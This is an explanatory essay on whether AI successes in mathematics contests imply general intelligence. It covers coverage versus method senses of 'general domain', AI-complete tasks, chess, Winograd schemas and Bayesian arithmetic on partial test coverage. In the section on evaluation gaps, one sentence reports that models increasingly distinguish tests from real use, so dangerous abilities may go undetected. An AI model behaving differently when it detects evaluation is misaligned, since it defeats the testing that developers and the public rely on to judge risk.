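# What "general domain" means, and when success in part of a domain is evidence of general ability

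## What is the inference from one success to general ability?

People who follow AI often infer general ability from one impressive success. When an AI system does something hard in mathematics, they conclude that it must be close to general intelligence because mathematics is a broad subject. Whether that follows depends on what makes a domain "general" and how much success in one part of a domain reveals about the rest.

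The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which pre-university students, six to a country, face six very hard problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In a well-known case from July 2025, an AI model from Google DeepMind solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. An experimental model from OpenAI reached the same score. Both were language models, programs that read and produce text, and both wrote their proofs in ordinary prose under the students' time limit. A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced full marks for their own models, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

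Some people saw the gold medals as evidence of much more than mathematical ability. Luong and Lockhart placed their work "on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the range of human intellectual abilities). Cuthbertson (2025) reported in a newspaper article, *DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold*, that both companies saw the result as a step towards human-level intelligence. People had suggested such a link before any system won. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview with the mathematics educator, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalled a question from their first conversation three years earlier: once an AI could take IMO gold, "wouldn't that just be AGI?" Sanderson had replied that gold would be one more of the many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) that AI was passing.

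The reasoning usually comes compressed into a question or a headline. Written out, it has five steps:

1. Mathematics is a general domain.
2. The IMO is fairly hard mathematics.
3. Language models did the IMO.
4. So language models can do well in a general domain.
5. So language models may be generally intelligent.

### The terms

Several words in these lines need a fixed meaning before anyone can check whether each line follows from the earlier ones. One example is a cook who can make every dessert but no main course.

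A *task* is one thing to do, with a standard for whether it has been done, such as making a lemon tart that sets or roasting a chicken until there is no pink at the bone. A *domain* is a set of tasks that people group under one name, such as cooking, mathematics or legal research. A *sub-domain* is a part of a domain whose tasks can be done with the same methods. Olympiad geometry is a sub-domain of mathematics, and desserts are roughly a sub-domain of cooking, since a cook can make most of them by weighing, whisking and baking.

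*General competence* in a domain is the ability to succeed across it, including on kinds of task that the cook has never practised and no examiner has set. *Partial coverage* is success on some of a domain's tasks together with failure, or no test at all, on the rest. The dessert cook has partial coverage of cooking, and making more desserts well doesn't change that. A restaurant that has only ordered desserts from a new cook has seen partial coverage and doesn't yet know whether the cook has general competence.

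A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The IMO works as a benchmark, with six problems worth seven points each. A cookery exam of ten desserts would too, and the dessert cook and a chef who can cook anything would both score ten out of ten on it.

AGI is the hardest of these terms to define because writers use it differently. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) defines it as "human-level understanding and reasoning", which emphasizes how well a system thinks. Defining it by the range of human abilities emphasizes how many things a system can do. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) asks whether an AGI has learned many particular skills or a few powerful ways of learning. The choice of definition affects how hard Step 5 is to reach. Someone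 who means human-level reasoning can treat a hard proof as a direct sample of it, while someone who means the range of human abilities has so far seen only one of many.

"General-purpose AI" is a different term with a much lower bar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses it for any model that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. The experts include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because users can adapt such models to several kinds of work, but nobody would call AlphaFold 3 generally intelligent. So when a company announces that a general-purpose model has won a medal, the word "general" describes the sort of system it entered and doesn't support step 5.

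### The missing premise

The first three lines of the argument are premises, and the last two are conclusions. Line 4 depends on the meaning of "do well in", which has a weak and a strong reading.

On the weak reading, a system does well in a domain if it does well at something that belongs to it. Line 4 then follows from the first three, because the IMO belongs to mathematics and the models did well at it. But line 5 doesn't follow from line 4 without a further statement, something like "a system that does well at one hard part of a general domain is probably intelligent in general".

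On the strong reading, doing well in a domain means doing well across all of it. This makes line 5 much easier to reach, since a system that could do everything in a broad enough domain would have a good claim to general intelligence. But the gap is now one line earlier, because getting from the IMO to the whole of mathematics requires a premise like "a system that solves olympiad problems can solve the other kinds of mathematical problem too".

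Readers can easily miss the gap if they accept line 4 in a weak sense and then draw a conclusion that requires a stronger one. The wording is the same in both senses, so the text doesn't show the change.

The same five-step argument can be made about the dessert cook. Cooking is a broad domain. A wedding cake is fairly hard cooking. The cook has made a wedding cake. So the cook can do well in a broad domain, and so the cook may be able to make dinner. The first three steps are true, but this cook can't make dinner. The example doesn't settle whether the inference works for language models, whose mathematical abilities may be much more closely related than this cook's cooking abilities. But it does show that support for the fifth step has to come from some fact about how the models' abilities are related, and the five steps contain no such fact.

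The conclusion in line 5 still needs such a premise, even though it is hedged with "may". A hedged premise would be enough, such as that most systems that solve olympiad problems are also good at most other things. But that is still an empirical claim that needs justification.

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an *enthymeme*. *Enthymemes* (2006) reproduces the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, which says that an enthymeme is invalid if taken literally but becomes valid once one adds premises that seemed too obvious to state. *Enthymeme*, a reference entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, gives the stock example "you are a man, so you are fallible". The speaker leaves out "men are fallible", and every listener supplies it without noticing. Ordinary talk is full of such arguments, and most do no harm because everyone would supply the same premise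 and accept it. They can do harm when listeners supply different premises, or when they would hesitate over the premise if they saw it written down.

### How people fill the gap

People who reason from mathematics to general ability do in fact supply different sentences.

One common argument for the inference is based on difficulty. Patel asked the 2023 question because the olympiad problems were so hard that a system able to solve them ought to manage anything a person can do. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, made a more careful version of the argument in November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Wang recalled that in December 2024 models began to solve the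 hardest problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. Wang held that those problems require far more intellectual ability than most engineers and business professionals need in their daily work, and concluded that the remaining obstacle to AI greatly surpassing people in every field is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence. This argument depends on the premise that tasks can be ranked on a single scale of intellectual demand, so that anyone who can do the most demanding ones has the intelligence for the rest. Wang doesn't claim that a system with enough intelligence for a job can already do it, since the system would still need the know-how.

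Another candidate concerns how developers train a language model. In the first stage, pre-training, they have a neural network (a large web of simple connected units) predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, and adjust the strengths of its connections whenever it predicts wrongly. In the second stage, post-training, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the connections to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is called reinforcement learning. Mathematics and computer code suit the second stage especially well because a program can often check the answer.

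Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, two of the three people behind OpenAI's olympiad model, discussed it with Scientific American. Wei said the team had used general-purpose methods on hard problems in the hope that the methods would also work outside mathematics. Hsu said that earlier reasoning models had done best on problems with a single correct number as the answer, whereas a proof several pages long is harder to grade and, in that respect, closer to the work people want help with. Their hope rests on the premise that if a way of training produces olympiad proofs, a similar way of training should produce good work elsewhere. In this argument "general" describes the training method, whereas the five steps seemed to use it to describe how much a domain contains.

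Wei also offered a measure of progress that depends on neither idea, which is how long a problem takes someone very good at mathematics. A fifth-grade homework problem takes a second or two, an AIME problem about ten minutes, and an IMO problem ninety minutes. Language models had progressed from the first kind of problem to the last in about two years. If mathematics is used to measure how long a model can sustain work, the unstated premise is that the result would be the same for other kinds of work, such as editing a long document or running a project.

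One of these premises can be true while another is false. Training methods might carry over to new fields even if difficulty is no guide, and a model might sustain coherent work for ninety minutes on a proof but only ten on a spreadsheet. So two people can agree that the IMO result was a sign of general ability but, because they rely on different premises, disagree about what evidence would change their minds.

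### What rests on the inference

Forecasts rest on this inference. By June 2026, Patel thought that Sanderson's less enthusiastic answer about the IMO had been right, but in November of that year he wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reasons from domains where answers are easy to verify to AI research, and then from automated AI research to all other fields. This chain is longer than the five steps, but its first step also treats success in some tasks as evidence about others. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, so that first step makes a large difference to the forecast.

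Whether success in a few areas is evidence of general ability also matters to investors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure, and the return depends partly on how many kinds of work the systems can do. Hanson compares the situation to a nation that trains its people mainly in mathematics and then tries to live by selling mathematical advice to the world, although world demand for such advice is far too small. Hanson grants that AI has made fast gains in mathematics and coding, but sees little traction in most other jobs and argues that AI firms' revenue has levelled off far below what would justify their spending. An investor who expects the gains to spread will see the same record as an early stage of something much larger. According to Hanson, people had already long debated by 1984 whether AIs that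 are "super"-intelligent in a few key areas could then learn nearly everything else far more easily.

Safety decisions may be the most awkward case, because developers have to make them before the evidence is available. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. The models' better performance on scientific knowledge had prompted the worry. These developers were inferring from test scores what a novice could do in a real laboratory with a model's help. This is an inference from some tasks to others, like the one from the olympiad to general intelligence. But a developer can act on it without believing its conclusion, since even a modest chance of helping someone build a weapon is reason enough for a safeguard.

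Developers can err by treating a good test score as evidence of general competence, or a poor one as evidence of inability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current abilities as "jagged", meaning that the same system excels on difficult benchmarks and fails at some basic tasks. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Tests often overstate a system's ability because they leave out complications found in real work. But the report also notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Developers may therefore trust a system with work it will do badly, or release one that can do more than they realized.

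## What can "general domain" mean?

The first step of the argument, that mathematics is a general domain, can mean two things. In the *coverage sense*, a domain is general if it is so broad that anyone who can do everything in it must be generally capable. In the *method sense*, a domain is general if its ways of thinking are typical of many other domains, so that training methods that work in it should work elsewhere. In the online exchange from which the five steps come, people agreed that mathematics is general but meant different things by it.

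### The exchange

The exchange took place in the comments on Zvi (2025), *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, a blog post arguing against critics and White House officials who took the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a sign that AGI was far away. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought the olympiad results were the more important evidence. In Nesov's view, it was much less clear before those results whether a language model of roughly the present size could be the core of an AGI, but now people could no longer rule it out. The models of 2025 still weren't AGIs, because they lacked *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, as an employee does over years in a job. But adding that ability might not require a much bigger model.

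Nesov argued that olympiad problems are close to the limit of human ability in a "somewhat general domain" and have no simple answer key, since a grader has to read a proof in prose and judge whether it holds. Most technical problems share both features, so the result was evidence that similar training would soon let models solve many other kinds of technical problems. Nesov made an exception for problems that take people a long time and depend on new, specialized ideas, because solving those would require continual learning.

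Another commenter said the phrase "general domain" was poisoning Nesov's thinking. If a domain is general, this critic argued, then someone who can do everything in it is generally capable. But someone who can do only half of it may be generally competent in the domain, or may be competent in one sub-domain but not in the domain as a whole, and an observer has to find out which. The critic complained that the word "general" lets people skip this question because it makes the answer seem already known. An olympiad medal leaves the question open. Every olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon, while much of mathematics consists of choosing questions and inventing definitions.

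Nesov replied that "general" had meant something else, namely that the mental moves mathematics requires are "not overly weird". He thought that methods that can train an olympiad winner are therefore probably close to methods that can train a solver of many other problems. Such moves include trying a small case first and working backwards from the goal, and an engineer looking for a fault in a circuit does both. Nesov granted that olympiad mathematics uses a fairly narrow set of tools, but thought that other technical fields need more tools of the same kind. He accepted that gaps might remain, but thought they were no longer obvious.

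The critic then wrote out the five steps as a reconstruction of what Nesov seemed to be saying, and asked whether Nesov had meant the narrower claim that solving mathematical problems *with known methods* is a general domain. The critic argued that in either case, the concept of a general domain didn't justify going from step 4 to step 5.

The critic is right about the five steps, but Nesov's explanation amounts to a different argument:

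1. A certain way of training produced olympiad-level proofs.
2. Many other technical problems require similar kinds of thinking.
3. So a similar way of training should produce models that solve many of those problems.

This argument is a forecast about models that developers could train next, not a claim about what else the gold-medal model can already do. Its weak point is the second premise, which compares the moves that *people* make in different fields. A training method may depend on other things, such as whether anyone can grade a million attempts, and two problems that feel alike to a person may differ greatly in how hard they are to grade. Nesov partly answered this worry by pointing out, as OpenAI's Hsu did, that olympiad proofs are also hard to grade. Hsu's colleague Noam Brown made the same point in a thread that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

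The forecast also does not extend to AGI, since it covers technical problems and leaves out continual learning. A participant in the same discussion remarked that efficient continual learning "sounds a lot like AGI", so calling it the one missing piece gives little indication of how much work is left.

### What would count as evidence

The dessert cook shows how much the two senses differ. Suppose a cookery school trained this cook by having them watch a teacher, copy the dish, and take corrections until it came out right. Someone who calls cooking general in the coverage sense can test whether the cook is generally capable by ordering soup, bread and a roast. If the cook burns the roast, they aren't generally capable. But the burnt roast is hardly evidence against calling cooking general in the method sense, because nobody has yet tried teaching the cook to roast. To test that claim, the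 school would have to use the same method on main courses and see whether it works.

The coverage sense requires testing a finished system across the whole domain, particularly on the parts nobody trained it for. The method sense requires evidence of transfer, from experiments that check whether training that worked on one kind of task also improves performance on another. A system could fail the coverage test badly even though its training method works almost everywhere. Developers might also cover a broad domain by building a separate method for each part of it, in which case their success wouldn't be evidence that any of those methods would work in another domain.

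The five steps seem stronger than they are because a reader can switch from one sense of "general domain" to the other partway through. If the reader keeps to the coverage sense, the argument has the familiar gap between the IMO and the whole of mathematics. In the method sense, step 4 means that a training method works in a domain whose thinking is typical, and step 5 can establish only that the method may work elsewhere. Neither sense supports the conclusion that "language models may be generally intelligent". Readers reach it by accepting step 1 because olympiad thinking resembles other thinking, and then drawing a conclusion that would follow only if the models had done everything in mathematics.

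The word "general" is similarly ambiguous in research on animal minds. In *Domains of generality*, Buskell (2017) argues that one proposal about how general intelligence evolved describes general intelligence in several non-equivalent ways. Until someone settles which is meant, nobody can judge whether the proposal explains how general intelligence evolved.

### Self-play, and having "some version" of a method

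The critic in the exchange also linked to an older argument about methods, TsviBT's (2023) *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. It discusses the common feeling that "we just need X" to get to AGI, where X might be memory, self-play or continual learning. Eventually a research paper presents some version of X, and people conclude that no other obstacle remains.

Self-play is the post's main example. A program plays a game against a copy of itself and learns from the results. Because its opponent is a copy, the program never runs out of games, and the games get harder as it improves. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi this way. Human intelligence also evolved through competition between creatures, so someone might infer that self-play is how general intelligence arises, and that researchers, who now have self-play, have most of what they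 need.

TsviBT doubts this, because the self-play in evolution, or in a group of children inventing a game, is far richer than an agent playing a board game against a copy of itself. Both are called self-play, but "most instances of a category are not the most powerful, most general instances". TsviBT compares the mistake to the politician's syllogism: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this.

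This is a problem for the method sense in particular. "Similar training methods" is also a category, and the version that works on olympiad proofs may be one of its weaker members. Nesov allowed for this by adding the condition that developers can adapt the methods to other areas. Continual learning is a harder case. Nesov thought it was the missing piece, and it is on TsviBT's list of Xs, so a paper announcing some form of it would not by itself show that developers have the form a general intelligence needs. TsviBT's argument removes one reason for thinking the existing version of a method is strong enough, but it doesn't show that the version is too weak.

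### Tasks that only a general intelligence could do

Computer scientists call a task that is general in the coverage sense *AI-complete*. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applies the term to any problem whose solution requires human-level intelligence. Its examples are building a system that sees as well as a person and building one that understands and speaks a language as well as a person. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, traces the term to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s.

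The name imitates *NP-complete*, a term from the theory of how hard problems are for computers. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. School timetabling is in NP because a finished timetable is easy to check for clashes, though finding one without clashes can take very long. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a computer can quickly convert every other problem in NP into it. Timetabling is NP-complete, so a fast method for all timetabling problems would be a fast method for everything in NP. A computer could convert any problem in NP into a timetabling problem, solve that, and translate the answer back. A method that worked for only half of all timetabling problems would not guarantee this, because the converted problem might be in the other half.

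Yampolskiy carries this over to AI by replacing NP with the problems that people can solve. The definition uses an imaginary "human oracle", which can do whatever at least one human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a computer can quickly turn any other problem the oracle can solve into it.

Yampolskiy's first example is the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In the proof, every problem the oracle can solve is written as text and has a text answer, so the judge can type the problem in as a question. A machine that could pass every possible Turing test could therefore solve every such problem.

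The proof is short because the judge may ask anything, so the test already contains every other task. This breadth also means that passing one real Turing test proves much less. A program that fools one judge for five minutes has answered perhaps twenty of the questions the judge could have asked.

Other tasks on the usual lists are AI-complete only if one describes them broadly enough. Yampolskiy quotes a 1992 encyclopedia of AI that includes vision only if "interpreting" an image is understood broadly enough. Naming the objects in a photograph wouldn't qualify. Yampolskiy counts question answering as AI-complete if a question may refer back to earlier ones. Machines could already answer standalone questions, as IBM's Watson showed by beating champions of the quiz show Jeopardy.

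Yampolskiy also offers a rough test for new candidates, which is whether every Turing-test question could be encoded as an instance of the task. Chess fails because a chessboard holds too little information. Olympiad problems fail too, because "Why do people bring flowers to a funeral?" can't be written as a problem in plane geometry. Mathematics as a whole is harder to judge, but anyone who thinks complete mathematical ability implies general intelligence would need an argument of this sort, and the five steps don't include one.

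Most tasks called AI-complete were never proven to be. Researchers tried them, failed, and concluded that they must require general intelligence. The 1991 Jargon File entry said that all attempts at vision and language so far had failed because of the context and intelligence they seemed to need. The 2003 version has the same sentence with the year changed. Lists of AI-complete tasks also included machine translation and working out which sense of a word a writer intends, and language models now do both well enough for everyday use. Perhaps these tasks never required general intelligence, perhaps the models have a good deal of it, or perhaps the models do most of each task but fail on a remainder that would require it. We can't tell which from the label "AI-complete", because it describes only what a complete solution would require.

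### Chess and the Winograd schemas

Chess had the same reputation long before the term existed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?*). Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and came close to calling chess AI-complete. He speculated that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone. A program that could beat everyone would, he suggested, have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry.

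In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could produce an extraordinarily good next move, but it could do nothing else. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had listed its limits in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after an earlier match that Kasparov won. It couldn't talk about poetry, learn, form abstractions, or even answer beginners' questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. (It won't, because bishops move diagonally.)

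The critic's warning about doing half of a domain doesn't apply to Deep Blue, which could play from any legal position and so covered its domain about as well as a machine could. The mistake was to think that chess was a general domain. A very fast search was enough to win, though it had been natural to suppose that a winning machine would have to plan, judge and remember the way people do when they play.

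Some researchers valued chess for a reason closer to the method sense. They called it the *drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed. As Ensmenger (2011) explains in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, they seem to have meant that chess was a simple, familiar system from which they could learn about more complex ones. Geneticists can learn from fruit flies without thinking that flies are nearly people, so Deep Blue's ignorance of poetry is no objection to this use of chess. A better objection is that its win taught researchers little about anything else. Hofstadter came to hold a view like this. In a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks, "so what?", because its play doesn't explain how people play or how Kasparov understands a board.

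The Winograd schemas were a later attempt to find a task that no narrow trick could solve. They are modeled on a sentence Terry Winograd gave in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know at once that "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about councils and protests to tell who "they" are. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, and developed it with Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They hoped a machine would need common sense to pass.

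In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% of the questions right. By 2019 a language model had passed 90% on the standard set. The researchers at the Allen Institute for AI who got that score suspected that the original sentences contained statistical clues, words that tend to appear near the right answer whatever the sentence means. They collected about 44,000 new problems and filtered them to reduce such clues. On the filtered problems the best model scored 79% and people scored 94%. So a program could do about as well as people on the original test while doing clearly worse on other questions of the same form, and it was still far from able to plan a day or run a household. Later models have closed much of the gap with people on the filtered problems.

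The schemas therefore failed as a mark of general intelligence for a different reason than chess did. Almost anyone would call common sense a general domain, but a few hundred sentences cover very little of it.

### The lookup table

The critic made one exception to the claim that doing everything in a general domain implies general intelligence, which is that the system must not be a giant lookup table. The idea goes back to the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 described a machine that could pass a Turing test without thinking. Its programmers write down in advance every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. To the judge, the machine would seem as intelligent as its programmers,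 but it only searches a list. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how something produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

Whether the exception matters depends on the definition of AGI. Block's machine qualifies, at least for conversation, if AGI means the range of things a system can do, but not if it means human-level understanding, which the machine lacks however many questions it answers. Under either definition, complete coverage proves capability but doesn't show how the system produces it.

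Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Zvi's post, applied a similar thought to language models. Ruthenis imagined an infinitely large flowchart that matches every possible series of observations to the action a general intelligence would take. If a computer could run it, the flowchart would serve as an AGI for all practical purposes, though it wouldn't be built like one. A finite flowchart could only approximate this, and the approximation would get worse quickly as the flowchart shrank. Ruthenis thinks language models are such approximations, and predicts that the ones people can afford to build will fall short. Ruthenis based this prediction partly on trying 2025 models as assistants in mathematical research and finding them worse than expected. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, which weakens the case for the prediction, though a correct proof doesn't show what kind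 of process produced it. Ruthenis also accepts that the distinction should make little difference to policy, since a good enough imitation of a general intelligence could be just as dangerous as a real one.

No one could build Block's machine. Suppose a conversation runs to a hundred words, with ten sensible ways to continue at each word. That makes 10^100 possible conversations, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. A real system that handled every conversation would therefore have to work out answers that nobody had stored. This reasoning doesn't apply to a small test, because a table with the answers to ten thousand exam questions fits easily on a phone.

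## Why is doing half of a domain different from doing all of it?

If a system can do every task in a domain, it can do whichever task someone names next. This follows from the word "every", so we don't need to know how the system works or which tasks resemble each other. If we know only that a system can do half the tasks, we can't conclude that it can do the next one, because that task may be in either half.

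If a system can do half of the tasks in a domain, it has a 50% chance of being able to do one drawn at random. But people usually need a particular task done. A restaurant owner who needs a roast for a Saturday booking can't count on a new cook to make one just because the cook can make half of all dishes.

Testing can confirm that a system does all of a domain only if the domain is small enough to test completely. A single failure refutes the claim, so however many tasks the system passes, an untested one could still prove it wrong. A claim that a system covers a domain therefore nearly always rests on a sample of tasks, and its strength depends on how the sample was chosen.

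### Four ways to do half

Suppose a cooking exam has a hundred dishes, ten from each of ten categories, such as soups, breads, roasts and desserts. Four cooks take it, and each scores 50.

- The *erratic* cook can make any dish on the list, but each one comes out right only half the time.
- The *beginner* can make the five easiest dishes of every kind and none of the harder ones.
- The *patchy* cook can make fifty dishes scattered over the list, with no pattern that anyone has found.
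- The *specialist* can make every dish of five kinds and nothing of the other five.

Suppose the owner now wants a beef Wellington. The erratic cook can keep trying, and ten attempts will produce at least one good Wellington with a probability of 1 − (1/2)^10, or 99.9%. This works reasonably well if someone can check the dish before it leaves the kitchen. Repetition doesn't help the other three cooks, because if they fail the first time, they will fail every time. To predict whether the beginner will succeed, the owner needs to know how hard a Wellington is. For the specialist, the owner needs to know whether roasts are among the five kinds. The owner can only find out whether the patchy cook can make a Wellington by ordering one.

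The cooks differ even more on a job that needs several dishes. At a banquet with one dish of each of the ten kinds, the erratic cook gets them all right about once in a thousand times, the specialist never does, and the beginner always does if the dishes are easy.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes the same point about AI tests. Two systems can have the same average score although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so the average alone can't distinguish them or predict how either will do when the mix of tasks changes. The paper proposes plotting success against difficulty. This would identify the beginner but not the specialist, who scores 50% at every level of difficulty.

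### Ten successes in one sub-domain, or one in each of five

The specialist is the hardest of the four to detect, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a domain has ten sub-domains, and a tester knows that a system is one of two types and considers them equally likely before testing. A general system succeeds on 95% of the tasks in every sub-domain. A partial system succeeds on 95% of the tasks in five sub-domains and 5% in the other five, so it averages 50%.

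The tester uses Bayes' rule to update the odds, multiplying them by the probability of the results if the system is general, divided by their probability if it is partial.

Say the tester picks one sub-domain at random, sets ten tasks from it, and sees ten successes.

- A general system does this with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.599.
- For a partial system, there is a 1/2 chance that the tester picked a strong sub-domain, where ten successes again have probability 0.599. There is a 1/2 chance that the tester picked a weak one, where ten successes have probability 0.05^10, about one in ten trillion. Together this makes about 0.299.
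- The ratio is 0.599/0.299, or 2. Odds of 2 to 1 mean that the chance of "general" is 2/3.

The first success accounts for nearly all of the increase in the chance that the system is general. It has probability 0.95 for a general system and 0.50 for a partial one, which raises that chance to 65.5%. The other nine successes add about one percentage point, and a thousand more would not take it past 2/3. After a few successes, the tester is practically certain that the system is good at this sub-domain. The remaining doubt is about the other nine sub-domains, and further tasks from this one have no bearing on them.

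Now suppose the tester instead picks five different sub-domains at random and sets one task in each, and the system succeeds at all five. For a general system the probability is 0.95^5, or 0.774. For a partial system it depends on how many of the five are strong ones. There are 252 ways to choose five sub-domains out of ten:

| Strong sub-domains among the five | Ways to choose them | Probability of five successes |
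|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1 or 0 | 26 | almost 0 |

Averaged over the 252 ways, the probability is 0.0080. The ratio is 0.774/0.0080, or about 97, so the chance of "general" is about 99%. The tester has learned far more from half as many tasks. Even four successes and one failure across five sub-domains leave the chance at 64%, almost as high as ten successes out of ten in a single sub-domain.

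All of this depends on the tester choosing sub-domains at random. Suppose the developers trained the system for one particular sub-domain, and the tester picks that one because everyone knows the system is good at it. A partial system is then certain to be tested where it is strong, so ten successes have probability 0.599 for both types. The ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 1/2. Testing five sub-domains doesn't help if the tester chose all five for this reason, since the probability is then 0.774 for both types.

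Most real choices are somewhere in between. If q is the chance that the tester picks a sub-domain where a partial system is strong, then ten successes there raise the chance that the system is general to about 1/(1 + q). That is 2/3 for a random pick, where q is 1/2, and 56% when q is 0.8. A company that chooses which result to announce probably has a q close to 1.

The calculation is simpler than real testing because it allows only two types of system and assumes that the tester knows where one sub-domain ends and the next begins. If two sub-domains that seem different need the same skill, success in both is little more evidence of generality than success in one. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who already thinks that abilities tend to occur together, and starts at nine to one for "general", will only move from 90% to 95% after the ten successes in one sub-domain.

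### How much a clean record rules out

A tester can also do without the two types and ask what a run of successes shows about the failure rate across a whole domain. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of getting through n random tasks without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The tester looks for the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. With no failures in n random tasks, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 tasks.

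This is a strong result from a modest number of tasks, and it holds however large the domain is. But the tasks have to come from the whole domain. Suppose that they come from only a share p of it. The bound of 3/n then applies to that share, and nothing stops the system from failing at everything in the rest. The bound for the whole domain becomes:

p(3/n) + (1 − p)

With 300 tasks and half the domain covered, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5, or 50.5%. Passing all 300 tasks limits failures to 1% only in the half that was tested, and the system could still fail every task in the other half. Testing ten times as many tasks from the same half would lower the bound only to 50.05%, while drawing the original 300 from nine-tenths of the domain would lower it to 10.9%.

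The 50.5% figure is a worst case. The system may be excellent in the untested half, but a tester needs a reason other than the 300 results to think so.

### What counts as one task

The bound and the cooks' scores both rely on counting tasks, but someone has to decide how to divide the domain into tasks, and that choice can change a cook's score even when the cooking is the same. For example, on a shorter exam of ten dishes, a cook gets five right, including a lemon tart, and scores 50%. If the examiner counts the tart as ten tasks, such as making the pastry, lining the tin and zesting the lemons, and the cook passes them all, the score rises to 14 out of 19, or 74%. If the examiner instead splits a failed roast into ten tasks, and the cook fails them all, the score falls to 5 out of 19, or 26%.

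There is also no natural way to weight the tasks. An examiner could weight dishes by how often customers order them, how long they take or what they sell for, and a cook who covers half the domain on one weighting may cover a fifth or nine-tenths on another. Dhar and colleagues complain that an average that ignores difficulty changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also worries that measures of AI capability lack an even scale. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same increase in temperature, a benchmark point needn't always represent the same increase in ability. So a score of 50% doesn't mean half of the ability, even if everyone agrees on the list of tasks and their weights.

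### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is built around the word "half". It comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR gets skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them, though for some tasks it has only an estimate. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve for how the chance of success p falls as the human time t grows:

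p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the horizon. The number β determines how steeply that chance falls as t increases. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs for it, and a model usually needs much less. Horizons have risen very fast. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By November 2026, the horizon was about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

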